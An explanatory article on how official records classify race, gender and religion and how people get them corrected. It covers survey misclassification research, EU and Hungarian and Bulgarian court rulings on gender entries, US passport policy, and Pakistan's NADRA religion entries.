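In this version of the article, observers mislabelled more than a third of American Indian participants, compared with less than 5% of white, Black and Asian participants. *Inconsistency within Expressed and Observed Racial Identifications* (Pirtle and Brown, 2016) reports that the published article put the share for American Indians at 58%.

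The interviewer's label is unlikely to have caused the distress by itself, since it was only an entry in a survey file. The study treats the interviewer as a stand-in for the teachers, classmates and employers who see the person every day. If an interviewer takes someone for white, other people probably do too.

Simon Cheng and Brian Powell objected in 2011 that many of these people may not have been misclassified. Of the 436 respondents who called themselves American Indian in the survey's third wave, in 2001 and 2002, 80% had not done so in the first. If a man called himself white at sixteen and American Indian at twenty-three, an interviewer who recorded him as white at twenty-three would have matched his earlier answer, even though the label contradicted his current one. The third wave also dropped the option "Other", which could have led more Hispanic respondents to choose "American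 Indian".

Campbell and Troyer published a reply the same year. Pirtle and Brown cite it, among other research, as evidence that people have a sense of how others classify them. This evidence supports the proposed cause, because people are unlikely to be upset by a misperception they never notice. It does not settle how to treat someone whose own answer has changed. The man in the example was misclassified if the standard is self-identification at the time of the interview, but someone whose standard is a stable identity would not count him as misclassified.

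Pirtle and Brown looked at the changes themselves. They took 904 Add Health respondents whom either the interviewer or the respondent had labelled American Indian in at least one of the two waves. For some of them, the respondent's own answer had changed between waves. For others, one interviewer had recorded "American Indian" and another had not. This table shows their mental health in the third wave, before any adjustment:

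| | Number of people | Had seriously considered suicide in the past year | Had received counselling in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer changed | 697 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Own answer stayed the same | 176 | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| Interviewers' label changed | 161 | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Interviewers' label stayed the same | 81 | 6.6% | 5.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Pirtle and Brown then adjusted for mental health in the first wave and for factors such as age, sex and parents' education. A change in people's own answers was still not linked to depression, suicidal thoughts or counselling. A change in the interviewers' label was linked to more depressive symptoms and more suicidal thoughts, mainly among people with light skin. Pirtle and Brown suggest that being hard to classify is itself distressing.

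This weakens one alternative explanation of the original finding, that people whose sense of their own race is unsettled are more distressed to begin with. But the result for interviewers' labels is based on fewer than 230 people and appears only after adjustment. It also measures disagreement between two interviewers, not between an interviewer and the respondent.

### What a comparison of groups can show

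A cross-sectional study, which measures everything at one point in time, can show that people whom others misclassify are worse off on average, and by how much, but not that misclassification is the cause. Knowing the average difference may be enough for a health service deciding whom to offer support.

A gap like Campbell and Troyer's could arise even if misclassification did not cause suicidal thoughts. Suppose 100 American Indians live near their tribe, where observers usually recognise them and 5% have suicidal thoughts. Another 100 live far away, where observers usually take them for another race and 15% have suicidal thoughts because they are isolated. In each place, the rate is the same whether or not observers get their race right, but misclassified people have a higher rate overall because most of them live far away.

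| People with suicidal thoughts | Observer sees another race | Observer sees American Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Near the tribe | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| Far from the tribe | 12 of 80 | 3 of 20 |
| Everyone | 13 of 100 | 7 of 100 |

The whole difference in risk comes from where people live, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that misclassification nearly doubles the risk. Comparing people within each place would reveal this, if the survey had recorded where they live.

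Following the same people over time, as Pirtle and Brown did, helps show whether depression came before the label. If someone was already depressed in the first wave, a label recorded years later cannot have caused that depression. But adjusting for earlier mental health does not remove every hidden cause. For instance, Pirtle and Brown's list of adjustments does not include where people lived.

### Whether the direction of the error matters

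The effects of misclassification may also depend on how society treats the group a person is mistaken for belonging to. *Applying a status perspective to racial/ethnic misclassification* (2010) compared people whom others placed in a lower-status group than their own with people whom others classified correctly. The misclassified people had 3.3 times the odds of reporting physical symptoms in response to racial treatment, and 2.9 times the odds of reporting emotional symptoms. These figures compare odds, not risks, so if 10% of correctly classified people reported emotional symptoms, about 24% of the misclassified people would, not 29%.

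This pattern could reflect discrimination more than contradiction. A man whom strangers mistake for a member of a despised group may suffer because they treat him badly, as they would if he belonged to it. A New Zealand study, *Investigating the Relationship between Socially-Assigned Ethnicity, Racial Discrimination and Health Advantage*, found that people who identified as European and thought others saw them that way reported the best health. Reported health was worse for every other combination, including people who identified with another group but thought others saw them as European. The comparison cannot show whether contradiction or some other disadvantage explains their worse health.

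*Socially-assigned race and health*, a review of research on the race that others assign to people, found mixed results in seven studies of mental health. Five linked assigned race to poorer mental health. In one of the other two, people who identified as white but whom interviewers classified as Black had fewer depressive symptoms than people who were Black by both measures. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* found that prisoners who thought others saw them as Latino reported less distress, after accounting for how they identified themselves. The findings on American Indians may therefore not apply to other groups, or to the same group in a different setting.

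## Correcting a gender entry in an official register

A gender entry in an official register appears on documents that border guards, employers and hotel staff read. A mistake in it therefore matters more to the person concerned than a survey interviewer's mistake about race, which need not change how the state treats anyone. People in the European Union have two main legal routes to changing an entry. Data protection law gives them a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and free movement law limits what a country may record about its citizens who have lived elsewhere in the EU. Otherwise each country makes its own rules on recording sex and gender, and some allow no change at all.

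### The right to rectification

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds public authorities as well as companies. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. They make the request to whoever controls the data, which for a public register is the authority that keeps it.

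The authority normally has a month to make the correction or explain its refusal. A person whose request fails can complain to the national data protection regulator or go to court. If the authority corrects the entry, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it has passed the data to, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A European hospital that corrected Sami's file would normally have to inform the insurer that had copied it.

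An authority may refuse a correction if the entry is accurate or the evidence is too weak. Article 23 lets a country restrict the right further, but only through legislation, not through administrative practice or internal rules. The legislation must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate to an aim such as public security.

Whether a gender entry is accurate depends on the register's purpose. Suppose Sami lived in the EU. "Female" would be misleading in a register that police use to check who he is, since he lives as a man and looks like one. It would be accurate in a birth register that by law records what a midwife observed. Changing it to "male" on a cervical screening list could stop his invitations. Accuracy is less clear when one register serves several purposes.

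### Deldits: a refugee registered as female

In 2014 Hungary gave refugee status to an Iranian identified in court papers as VP. He had applied on the grounds that he was transgender, and submitted certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stating that he was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum authority accepted this as a reason to protect him, but recorded him as female in its register of refugees.

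In 2022 VP used the same certificates to request a correction under the GDPR. The authority refused because he had not proved he had undergone gender reassignment surgery. He sued, and the Budapest High Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the correction and whether Hungary could require proof of surgery. The High Court explained that Hungarian law had no procedure for recognising a trans person's gender.

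The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2025, in a case known by the invented name Deldits, that the authority must correct a gender entry that is inaccurate for the register's purpose. It left the Budapest judges to determine that purpose. However, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the court's press release on the case, indicates that if Hungary collected the data to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to his "lived gender identity", not the one assigned at birth.

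According to the judgment extracts in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), Hungary could not use its lack of a gender recognition procedure to justify refusing to correct a gender entry. EU countries can decide how they recognise gender, but they must comply with EU law when they do so. A national law is in principle incompatible with EU law if it prevents someone from meeting a condition for an EU right by failing to recognise their gender.

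The court held that the authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required", but never for evidence of surgery. The Hungarian surgery requirement did not satisfy Article 23, which requires legislation, because it was only an administrative practice. It also undermined the essence of the rights to bodily integrity and private life, and it was unnecessary because a medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, could be enough to keep the register reliable.

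The formal ruling bars a surgery requirement imposed "by way of an administrative practice". Hungary probably could not put the same requirement in a statute either, because Article 23 requires legislation to respect the essence of fundamental rights.

The court did not rule on whether a person's own word is enough. VP already had certificates, so the court did not need to decide what an authority may reasonably ask of someone without a diagnosis. It also did not decide what happens when the disputed entry is a copy from another register.

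### The Hungarian supreme court's refusal

A 2020 Hungarian law barred any later change to the sex entry in the birth register, according to *Hungarian Parliament passes bill to ban legal gender recognition*, a statement by Háttér, the country's main LGBT association. The Registry Act had used the word *nem*, which can mean either sex or gender. The 2020 law replaced it with *születési nem* ("birth sex"), defined by primary sex characteristics and chromosomes. In April 2025 parliament also amended the constitution to state that human beings "shall be male or female", as Amnesty International reports in *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025*.

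A trans woman tried to get round the ban by asking for a correction to a different register, which holds residents' personal data and addresses and listed her as male. She relied on Deldits and pointed out that this register's column was headed "sex", not "sex at birth". She argued that "male" was inaccurate because she looked and lived as a woman.

Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, rejected her claim. The first public account came from Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*. The account comes from her side, since Attila Szabó, who heads the legal aid service of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, advised her lawyer. The judgment was still unpublished at the time.

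As Szabó describes it, the Kúria reasoned that the personal data register copies its "sex" entry from the birth register, which records biological sex at birth. The copied entry therefore has the same meaning, and "male" was accurate because it matched the source. The Kúria thought that letting the two registers differ would undermine legal certainty and trust in official records. It also held that the GDPR does not let a court add a new kind of data to a register, or give an existing column a new meaning, without legislation. It distinguished Deldits because the refugee register was a primary record, not a copy.

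Deldits itself gives this argument some support because it ties accuracy to a register's purpose. If a register exists only to repeat birth entries, a faithful copy of the entry is accurate regardless of how the person lives.

But an entry's origin does not determine its purpose. Szabó argues that officials use the personal data register to identify people in everyday dealings, the purpose that pointed to lived gender in Deldits. On this view, Hungary has filled an identification register from a source unsuitable for some people. He adds that Hungarian law allows the register's keeper to update it after a valid rectification request, so parliament cannot have meant every entry to match its source forever.

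The Kúria's reading would also let a government exempt almost any register from Deldits by copying its entries from the birth register. Oddly, VP may be entitled to a correction that a Hungarian citizen with the same evidence cannot get, because he was born in Iran and Hungary presumably had no birth entry of its own to copy. A defender of the ruling could reply that this difference arises because EU law leaves civil status to each country.

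Szabó's proposed remedy is less convincing than his criticism. He suggests recording sex at birth and current gender side by side, but accepts the Kúria's point that this would require legislation. In the meantime, he says, the personal data register could show only current gender, while the birth register keeps sex at birth. That needs no new column, but an office that takes "sex" to mean sex at birth would misread a few people's entries. So the case depends on what "sex" meant in this register before anyone asked for a change, and Szabó and the Kúria disagree about that.

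The woman's argument also relied partly on how other people perceive her. A woman at the start of her transition, whom strangers still take for a man, would find it harder to show by that standard that "male" is inaccurate. A rule based on self-identification would treat both women alike.

Szabó planned to take the case to Hungary's Constitutional Court. If that failed, he thought the case could go to the European Court of Human Rights, or the European Commission could bring a case against Hungary.

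Politics may change the law first. Viktor Orbán's government, which introduced the ban, has lost power, but a campaigner quoted in Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary* said the new government had repealed nothing so far. In early October 2026, Háttér was collecting signatures against the "sex at birth" law, according to Breizh-info's *Hongrie : le lobby LGBT veut abolir la loi Orbán* (2026), an article on a French site hostile to the campaign. Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reported that parliament voted on October 13 to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from an Orbán-era law. The vote concerned child protection, and it is unclear whether it affected the ban on changing birth entries.

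### Shipova: the free movement route

A year after Deldits, the EU's Court of Justice dealt directly with a birth register. K.M.H. is a Bulgarian trans woman who lives in Italy, where she began hormone therapy. Bulgaria had registered her as male at birth. In 2017 she asked the Bulgarian authorities to change the sex and name on her birth certificate, but they refused.

While her case was going through the courts, Bulgarian law became stricter. BTA's *Bulgarian Courts Must Not Refuse Transgender Persons' Gender Data Alteration* (2026), a report by the country's national news agency, describes two decisions. In October 2021 the Constitutional Court held that "sex" in the constitution has only a biological meaning, because moral and religious principles take priority over the interests of transgender people. In February 2023 the civil judges of the Supreme Court of Cassation concluded that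 Bulgarian law therefore did not allow courts to change a trans person's recorded sex, name or identification number. A panel of the same court later doubted whether this was compatible with EU law and asked the EU's Court of Justice to decide.

The Court of Justice based its ruling of March 12, 2026, known as Shipova or Shipov, on the right of EU citizens to live and travel in other member states, not on the GDPR. The court's press release, *Member State legislation which does not permit the amendment of the gender* (2026), explains that a woman whose identity card says "male" may have to dispel doubts about who she is, or whether the card is genuine, when she travels, works or meets the police, which makes it harder for her to use that right.

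A country can justify such an obstacle if it serves a public interest, is proportionate and respects fundamental rights. Bulgaria's did not meet these conditions. *Building on Strasbourg* (Ertuna Lagrand, 2026) shows how the court drew on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, which treats gender identity as part of private life and requires countries to provide a clear procedure for recognising it. EU law protects private life at least as strongly, so it does not allow a total ban.

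According to EAPIL's *CJEU* (2026), a note by an association of private international lawyers, the ruling covers sex, names and the personal identification number. The court added that Bulgarian judges must not follow their Constitutional Court's interpretation where it prevents them from applying EU law.

The court had gone less far in Mirin, a Romanian case from 2024, where Romania had to recognise a gender change that the applicant had already made legally in another country. A Romanian court has since recognised a change made elsewhere in the EU, according to ILGA-Europe's *Romanian court victory confirms recognition of trans identities across the EU*. K.M.H. had no Italian document for Bulgaria to recognise, and her only identity card did not match how she lived.

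Deldits and Shipova help different people:

| | Deldits | Shipova |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Right to accurate data | Right to move within the EU |
| Who can use it | Anyone whose data the GDPR covers, including refugees | EU citizens who have used their right to move |
| Registers in the case | A register of refugees | Civil status registers, including birth records |
| Main weakness | A state may argue that the register records something else | People who have never moved are left out |

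A Hungarian who has lived in Austria could use Shipova to challenge the "birth sex" rule itself, while one who has never left Hungary would have to rely on Deldits or human rights law. Szabó thinks Shipova makes the Kúria's position untenable, but the Kúria's case was about accuracy, so Shipova does not address the Kúria's argument about copied entries.

Legal experts dispute how much movement between EU countries is enough. Denitsa Lyubenova, K.M.H.'s lawyer, told BTA that Bulgarians could register as residents in another EU country, with no qualifying period of stay, and then return to seek recognition. A court might consider that too artificial. In *Sexual Citizenship via Free Movement* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Uladzislau Belavusau calls even K.M.H.'s own link to another country comparatively thin, because she was asking Bulgaria to amend Bulgarian records. The court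 had refused to apply EU law to a purely internal situation in an earlier case, McCarthy. Belavusau argues that in K.M.H.'s case it should have explained more clearly why living in Italy made the difference.

### What Bulgarian courts have done since

On July 22, 2026, Mediapool's *За първи път от 2020 г. ВКС допусна юридическа смяна на пола* reported that Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation had allowed four trans people to change their gender and names in the civil registers, its first such decisions since 2020. Different panels of judges decided the cases. One of the four, K.M.H., had made her first request nine years earlier.

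The fullest account in English comes from campaign groups, including two based in Bulgaria. According to TGEU's *Joint statement*, the court found that the constitution does not prohibit legal gender recognition and that earlier courts had read "sex" too narrowly. Judges must now recognise the gender of anyone who has a mental health diagnosis and a clear, lasting wish to live in that gender. They may not require surgery, but according to the statement, the court confirmed a requirement for hormone treatment.

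The hormone requirement may lead to further litigation. TGEU objects that hormones can cause infertility, and that the European Court of Human Rights has ruled against making recognition depend on sterility or on treatment likely to lead to it. Deldits explicitly rules out only proof of surgery, so it does not settle whether proof of hormone treatment can be required. A person who cannot take hormones for medical reasons would have a strong argument that a court may not "reasonably" require such proof.

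The court's reasoning about dignity and the constitution would also apply to Bulgarians who have never lived abroad, but it is not yet clear whether lower courts will apply it to them. The court called for a statute setting out a procedure, but Bulgaria has none, so much may depend on the judge. This has happened before. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Bulgarian applicant, Y.T., in 2020. ILGA-Europe's *Joint Statement* explains that the European Court later declared his complaint inadmissible because another Bulgarian court had already granted him recognition and he had not told the Strasbourg judges.

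### How much proof to ask for

Countries that allow changes differ in what they ask for and in who decides:

| Model | What the person provides | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A formal statement | The person, through a registrar | Germany's 2024 law |
| Medical evidence | A doctor's certificate or diagnosis | The authority that keeps the register | What Deldits permits |
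| Court order | In Bulgaria, a diagnosis, hormone treatment and a lasting wish | A judge | Bulgaria since July 2026 |
| No change | No evidence is enough | Nobody | Hungary's birth register |

Germany's Self-Determination Act, which took effect in November 2024, replaced a 1980 law that required two expert reports and a court decision. An adult now notifies the registry office, waits three months and then declares an entry of male, female, diverse or none. The person must affirm that the entry best matches their gender identity, and cannot change it again for a year. The registrar does not ask for medical evidence. These rules discourage impulsive changes, but they do not test whether a declaration is sincere. The parties that formed a government in 2025 agreed to review the law by the end of July 2026.

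Supporters of self-declaration argue that nobody has better evidence of a person's gender than that person. A psychiatrist who diagnoses gender dysphoria relies largely on what the patient says, so requiring a certificate may add cost, delay and intrusion without adding much information. It can also exclude people without access to a specialist. Court proceedings add more delay, and according to TGEU, K.M.H.'s old documents repeatedly revealed that she was trans and made it harder for her to find work.

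The argument for outside checks is that other people rely on the register. If a registrar has to accept every declaration, the state cannot stop someone from changing an entry to hide from creditors or to access a service for women. Requiring a certificate or hearing gives officials grounds to refuse, and may make sincere applicants less likely to face suspicion afterwards.

Whether to require a medical check depends partly on how common false claims are. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply sincerely and 10 do not. The check stops 8 of the 10 insincere applicants, but it also stops 50 sincere applicants who cannot get a certificate, so their entries stay uncorrected. If 200 people had applied insincerely, the same check would have stopped 160 of them and still only 50 sincere applicants. A full comparison would also have to weigh the harm from each kind of error. False claims cannot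 be counted from register data, because a false declaration is recorded in the same way as a true one.

A country can also make a false claim less useful. The German law lets owners of premises decide whom to admit, within the limits of discrimination law, and lets sports bodies set their own rules. The entry therefore has less effect than critics of self-declaration sometimes assume.

### Passports and driving licences in the United States

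The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's right to rectification, and passports and driving licences follow separate rules. The State Department used to let applicants choose the sex shown on their passport. President Trump's January 2025 order requires identity documents to "accurately reflect the holder's sex", which it defines as fixed at conception. Both the order and the GDPR require accuracy, but they judge it by different standards.

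According to the ACLU's case page for *Orr v. Trump*, its lawsuit challenging the policy, the State Department within 24 hours began holding some applicants' passports and supporting documents. It sent others new passports showing the sex assigned to them at birth. The ACLU sued on behalf of seven people, arguing among other things that the policy violates equal protection and the rights to travel and privacy. In 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the policy, first for six of the plaintiffs and then for many other trans passport holders.

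On November 6, 2025, the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce the policy while the case continues. The majority compared sex at birth with country of birth, which passports also show, and saw both as historical facts. This resembles the Kúria's reasoning. The Luxembourg court instead considers what happens when an official compares the document with the person holding it. A bearded man whose passport says "female" may well have to explain that entry at every border, which he does not have to do for his country of birth.

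In September 2026 the case was back in the trial court, where the two sides will exchange evidence until at least spring 2027. The policy therefore remains in force, and anyone who renews a passport risks getting one that lists their sex at birth.

To enforce the policy, officials must find out who has changed an entry before. Vaca (2026), in *Trump's State Department Admits to Investigating All Passport Applicants*, reports that the department checks every application for evidence of "a prior sex change". Officials use proxy inference to guess a person's history from possible signs such as an early renewal, a changed name or an unfinished part of the form. Many women change their names when they marry, so these checks must also flag many people who are not trans.

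Each state sets its own rules for driving licences. California has let drivers choose male, female or X without medical evidence since 2019. Texas accepted court orders to change the entry until August 2024. A Kansas law passed in February 2026 invalidated licences on which trans people had already changed the entry. A trans man in California may therefore carry a licence marked "M" and a passport marked "F", each accurate under the rules of the office that issued it.

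### The case for recording sex at birth

Some arguments for recording sex at birth are administrative. An entry that never changes makes it easier to match a person's records over a lifetime, and two offices looking up the same person will get the same answer. It also spares registrars from judging a person's identity. These are real advantages, but names and addresses change too, and registrars handle this by keeping a history of the changes.

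The medical argument is stronger. According to an article on the website Gay Sonoma, Hungary's Constitutional Court cited health care and criminal justice when it rejected a petition for legal gender recognition. The article disputes that either can justify a ban. In a 2025 review for the UK government, the sociologist Alice Sullivan criticised the National Health Service for letting patients change the gender marker on their records in a way that lost the record of their sex. She warned that this could affect their care and lead to missed screening.

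Changed entries can also distort statistics, especially where one sex is rare in the data. Suppose a country convicts 5,000 men and 100 women of robbery in a year. If 10 of the 5,000 change their entry to "female", the figure for men falls by 0.2%, but the figure for women rises by 10%. A researcher who did not know about the changes might think women had become more violent.

Single-sex services raise a different issue because they involve the interests of other users. Women in a refuge or a prison may object to sharing it with someone who is physically male, whatever the register shows. Supporters of recording sex at birth say staff need a reliable way to apply single-sex rules. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in Britain's Equality Act means biological sex, even for a trans person with a certificate that changes their legal gender. Trans people answer that a strict rule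 would send a trans man with a beard to the women's ward, which may also alarm the women.

### Whether two fields can serve both needs

None of these arguments requires passports to show sex at birth. A state could keep sex at birth in the birth register and show current gender on identity documents, as Szabó proposes. Hospitals could record both, and statisticians could then count the 10 people in the robbery example under either heading. They could also study trans people as a group, which is impossible with a single field, whether it records sex at birth or current gender.

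For medical purposes, even sex at birth is a rough guide. If Sami has had his cervix removed, he will still be invited to a screening he does not need if the list is based on sex at birth. A record of which organs a patient has would work better. German law already provides that the register entry does not determine what medical treatment someone receives.

Recording both facts in separate fields does not settle which field should apply. A prison governor who can see both "female at birth" and "man" still needs a rule about where to house the prisoner. For passports, the American government would choose the first field and the Luxembourg court the second. But the dispute would then be about how to use the information, and nobody would have to erase one fact to record the other.

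Storing both entries also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who can compare them can identify trans people. In 2025 Germany's interior ministry proposed new fields in the population registers for people's former gender entries and names. Critics feared this would amount to a list of trans people that many offices could consult. A hospital may need to know a patient's sex at birth, but an office that issues parking permits does not, so access to that entry would need stricter limits than access to the current gender entry.

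Some organisations do not need to record sex or gender at all. A French railway company required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket. In Mousse, decided two months before Deldits, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company did not need this information to sell a ticket.

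## Correcting or removing a recorded religion

People can change their religion by deciding to, and no physical examination can show what someone believes. An entry for religion therefore depends on what people say about themselves, or on what parents, clerks and courts say about them. If the entry is wrong, the state can change it, leave it blank, or delete the field from everyone's record. This table shows what each response would do for Sami, whose file lists him as a Muslim although he is not religious:

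| Response | What it solves | What it reveals | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change "Muslim" to "no religion" | The record matches what he says | That he has no religion and, to anyone who can see the old entry, that he left Islam | An official has to accept the change |
| Leave the entry blank | The record no longer contains a false statement | That he is an exception, if most people have a religion on file | A blank cannot prove that someone belongs to a minority |
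| Delete the field for everyone | He does not have to ask for anything | Nothing | Agencies need another way to decide who qualifies for jobs reserved for minorities |

### How Pakistan comes to record Christians as Muslims

In Pakistan, where more than 96% of people are Muslim, the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) issues identity cards. It asks applicants for their religion and keeps the answer in its database. The card itself does not show religion, although machine-readable passports do, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Country Information Report Pakistan* (2025). Christians can therefore carry a card for years without learning that NADRA has recorded them as Muslims. Parveen Asghar Bhatti, a Christian in Karachi, renewed her card in February 2018. She discovered the error in August 2020, when her son needed a birth certificate for a school examination,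 according to Razzaq's *What's in a name?* (2021), an article on the Pakistani news site Lok Sujag.

Some errors occur when staff infer a person's religion from their name. In 2012 NADRA admitted that one of its operators had entered "Islam" for Asif Mahmood, a Christian member of Punjab's provincial assembly, because of his "Muslim-sounding name". *Righting wrongs* (Shaukat, 2012) quotes the official statement. Much of the reporting on such cases comes from Christian advocacy outlets and the applicants' own lawyers, so an admission by the authority is especially good evidence. Software that infers religion from names could make the same mistake.

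Other errors happen because a clerk fills in the form and the applicant cannot read it, which an employer can exploit. Morning Star News' *Denial of Christian’s Effort to Correct ID Overturned in Pakistan* (2024), from a Christian news service, describes a brick kiln worker, Sufyan Masih, who put his thumbprint on a form that named him "Muhammad Sufyan" and gave his religion as Islam. He told the court that the kiln's owner had arranged this to enslave him.

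A wrong entry can also pass from parent to child. Mahmood had noticed the mistake on a form that NADRA sent him to check, and he reported it. His card arrived with no mention of religion, so he assumed NADRA had corrected its records. Then his son applied for a card and learned that he could not register as a Christian because his father was on file as a Muslim (Shaukat, 2012, *Losing your religion?*).

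NADRA's spokesman, Faiq Ali Chachar, told Razzaq that these were human errors. He said staff usually read the details back to applicants, although the law does not require it. A name such as Matthew or Masih is clearly Christian, but people of either religion may be called Anwar or Shahzad. Christian lawyers replied that NADRA had also registered people with unmistakably Christian names as Muslims. One of them, Nadia Hameed, argued that there were too many cases for all of them to be human error, and that some staff must have acted out of religious bias.

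The number of cases is weak evidence of bias. Suppose clerks forget to ask 1,000 applicants about their religion and enter "Islam" for all of them. In a country that is 96% Muslim, about 960 of these entries would be right and 40 would wrongly record non-Muslims as Muslim. Carelessness alone could thus produce many errors, all in the same direction.

Cases in which the name also changes are harder to explain this way. Rahul Masih, a 22-year-old Catholic, lost his identity card and applied for a duplicate. According to his lawyer in Morning Star News' *Christian in Pakistan Wins Faith Change on National ID Card*, NADRA issued one in the name of Sufyan Ali and recorded his religion as Islam. NADRA told the court that he had chosen to convert, but it produced no supporting documents. In October 2025, after seven months of litigation, a judge ordered a new card with his original name and religion.

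### Why a correction usually needs a court order

NADRA used to refuse all requests to change "Islam" to another religion. It made an exception for Mahmood, whose entry it corrected about a week after a newspaper reported his case. In March 2015, The Express Tribune's *By any other name* reported a new policy that let people born into another faith correct a wrong entry but did not let people who had left Islam change theirs. At the time, NADRA had blocked the cards of 456 applicants while it checked their requests.

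NADRA mainly checked the father's entry. If it listed him as a non-Muslim, the applicant needed no other documents, but if it listed him as a Muslim, NADRA would reject the request. This works badly when the father's entry is also wrong, because NADRA then treats the mistake that caused the child's false entry as proof that the entry is correct.

The rules became stricter because of a dispute about Ahmadis, who consider themselves Muslims but whom Pakistan has classed as non-Muslims since 1974. In February 2018 the Islamabad High Court heard that 10,205 people had changed their entry from Muslim to Ahmadi. A NADRA official said that the authority had no power to make such changes and that applicants had obtained them as corrections by submitting false statements. Justice Shaukat Aziz Siddiqui called the practice "tantamount to fraud and treason" and barred further changes to Muslims' recorded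 religion, according to The Express Tribune's *NADRA barred from changing religion of Muslims in CNICs* (2018). NADRA then required a court decree from anyone seeking to correct or change their religion, The Express Tribune's *NADRA’s court-ordered data sharing worries Ahmadis* reported.

Razzaq describes a rule that NADRA began applying in December 2018. Under it, a non-Muslim can change their recorded religion to Islam with an affidavit and the testimony of two people, but a Muslim cannot change theirs to another religion. A non-Muslim whom NADRA has registered as a Muslim by mistake must prove the mistake in court.

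The argument for the stricter check is that converts could pretend to be victims of a clerical error, so NADRA would end up registering conversions if it corrected entries on request. This is a problem only if the state may refuse to register conversions from Islam. Pakistan has no law against leaving Islam, and Article 20 of its constitution protects the right to profess a religion, "subject to law, public order and morality". Lazar Allah Rakha, the Christian lawyer who represented Rahul Masih, still sees a strong legal and social barrier to such conversions. He cites Article 227, which requires laws to conform to Islam, and the influence of traditional teaching on apostasy.

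Some judges have used that teaching in their decisions. The civil judge who first heard Sufyan Masih's case ruled that he could not return to Christianity, reasoning that everyone is born a Muslim and that a person who accepts Islam returns to that original condition. The judge added that Islam forbids forced conversion. In November 2024 a higher judge overturned the ruling. Masih's lawyer said that neither the cleric who had supposedly prepared the conversion certificate nor the two supposed witnesses had appeared in court.

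In a 2025 case, the Lahore High Court ordered NADRA to treat a woman's registration as a Muslim as a "mistaken entry" and issue a card recording her as a Christian, her lawyer says in Morning Star News' *Change in Religion on ID Card Ordered for Christian in Pakistan*. She had converted from Islam in 2009 and married a Christian. The original entry had presumably been correct when NADRA made it, but treating it as a mistake let the court help her without openly ruling that Muslims may change their entry. Other judges may not follow the decision, and most converts probably won't go to court, because doing so makes their conversion public.

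A rule that allows only the correction of clerical errors also does not clearly cover forced conversions. Sadiq Masih, another kiln worker, borrowed 400,000 rupees from his employer, mostly for his wife's medical treatment. In Morning Star News' *Christian’s Poverty Used to Force Conversion to Islam in Pakistan* (2026), his son says Sadiq converted under pressure while in debt and still prays as a Christian. Officials have told Sadiq's five children that they can register only as Muslims. If the son's account is right, the clerk correctly recorded a conversion that Sadiq had not freely chosen, so there may be no clerical error to correct.

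The form also treated non-Muslims differently. Muslims only had to state their religion, but a Hindu had to swear "I am not Muslim and belong to Hindu Religion". In *Har Lal v. Federation of Pakistan and others* (2023), the High Court of Sindh ordered the government and NADRA to redesign the form so that all citizens could state their faith without first denying another. Har Lal, the Hindu petitioner, had originally also argued that religion has no bearing on national identity, but his lawyer did not pursue this argument and the court left it for another case.

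### What depends on the entry

Pakistanis need an identity card for formal employment, voting, bank accounts and university. A dispute over religion can therefore disrupt many parts of a person's life if it prevents them from renewing the card.

The religion entry also determines who can use places reserved for minorities. The state reserves 5% of government jobs for them, although DFAT notes that this excludes Ahmadis. Punjab reserves 2% of places at public universities. Rakha says that recruitment systems rely on NADRA's data and automatically filter out Christians whom NADRA lists as Muslims. Employers may then report the post as vacant for lack of candidates. Mahmood nearly lost his minority seat in the assembly when an opponent asked a court to remove him because NADRA listed him as a Muslim, although his passport listed him as a Christian.

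Wrong religious entries can explain only part of the shortfall in minority hiring. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024) cites an official Pakistani inquiry that found nearly half of the posts reserved for minorities were empty. Eighty percent of the minority employees in the filled posts were in the lowest four of 22 pay grades. Sources told Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) that the government rarely hires minorities for management.

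Marriage and inheritance also depend on religion, because Pakistan has different family laws for different religious communities. A Christian recorded as Muslim may have trouble getting a church marriage recognised, and relatives may disagree about which inheritance rules apply.

Correcting the entry can also be dangerous, because it may look like leaving Islam. DFAT reports that converts can face violence from relatives or the community, and prosecution under the blasphemy laws. One of these laws punishes insults to religion with up to ten years in prison.

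### One applicant's route through the courts

Sarfaraz, a 42-year-old Catholic day labourer in Lahore, discovered the error on his card at a security checkpoint in September 2020, when a guard read out his name as "Muhammad Sarfaraz". Sarfaraz could not read, so he stopped further on and asked a passer-by to check. "Muhammad" was also part of his signature. He told Razzaq that a NADRA official had held his hand to help him sign when he renewed the card a few months earlier.

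One NADRA office sent him to another. The receptionist there said that mistakes in names were easy to fix. When he explained that he wanted to remove "Muhammad" because he was a Christian, she told him that he was asking for a change of religion, not a change of name. A senior official looked up his file, found his whole family registered as Muslims, and said that he would have to go to court.

Sarfaraz petitioned the Lahore High Court on September 18. The hearing began a month later because the pandemic had shortened court hours. Two neighbours and a relative swore that he had been a Christian since birth. The court then asked for documents, and he produced a letter from the Catholic Church. In April 2021 the court ruled in his favour because NADRA could not show that he had ever converted, and ordered his name changed to "Sarfaraz son of Anwar".

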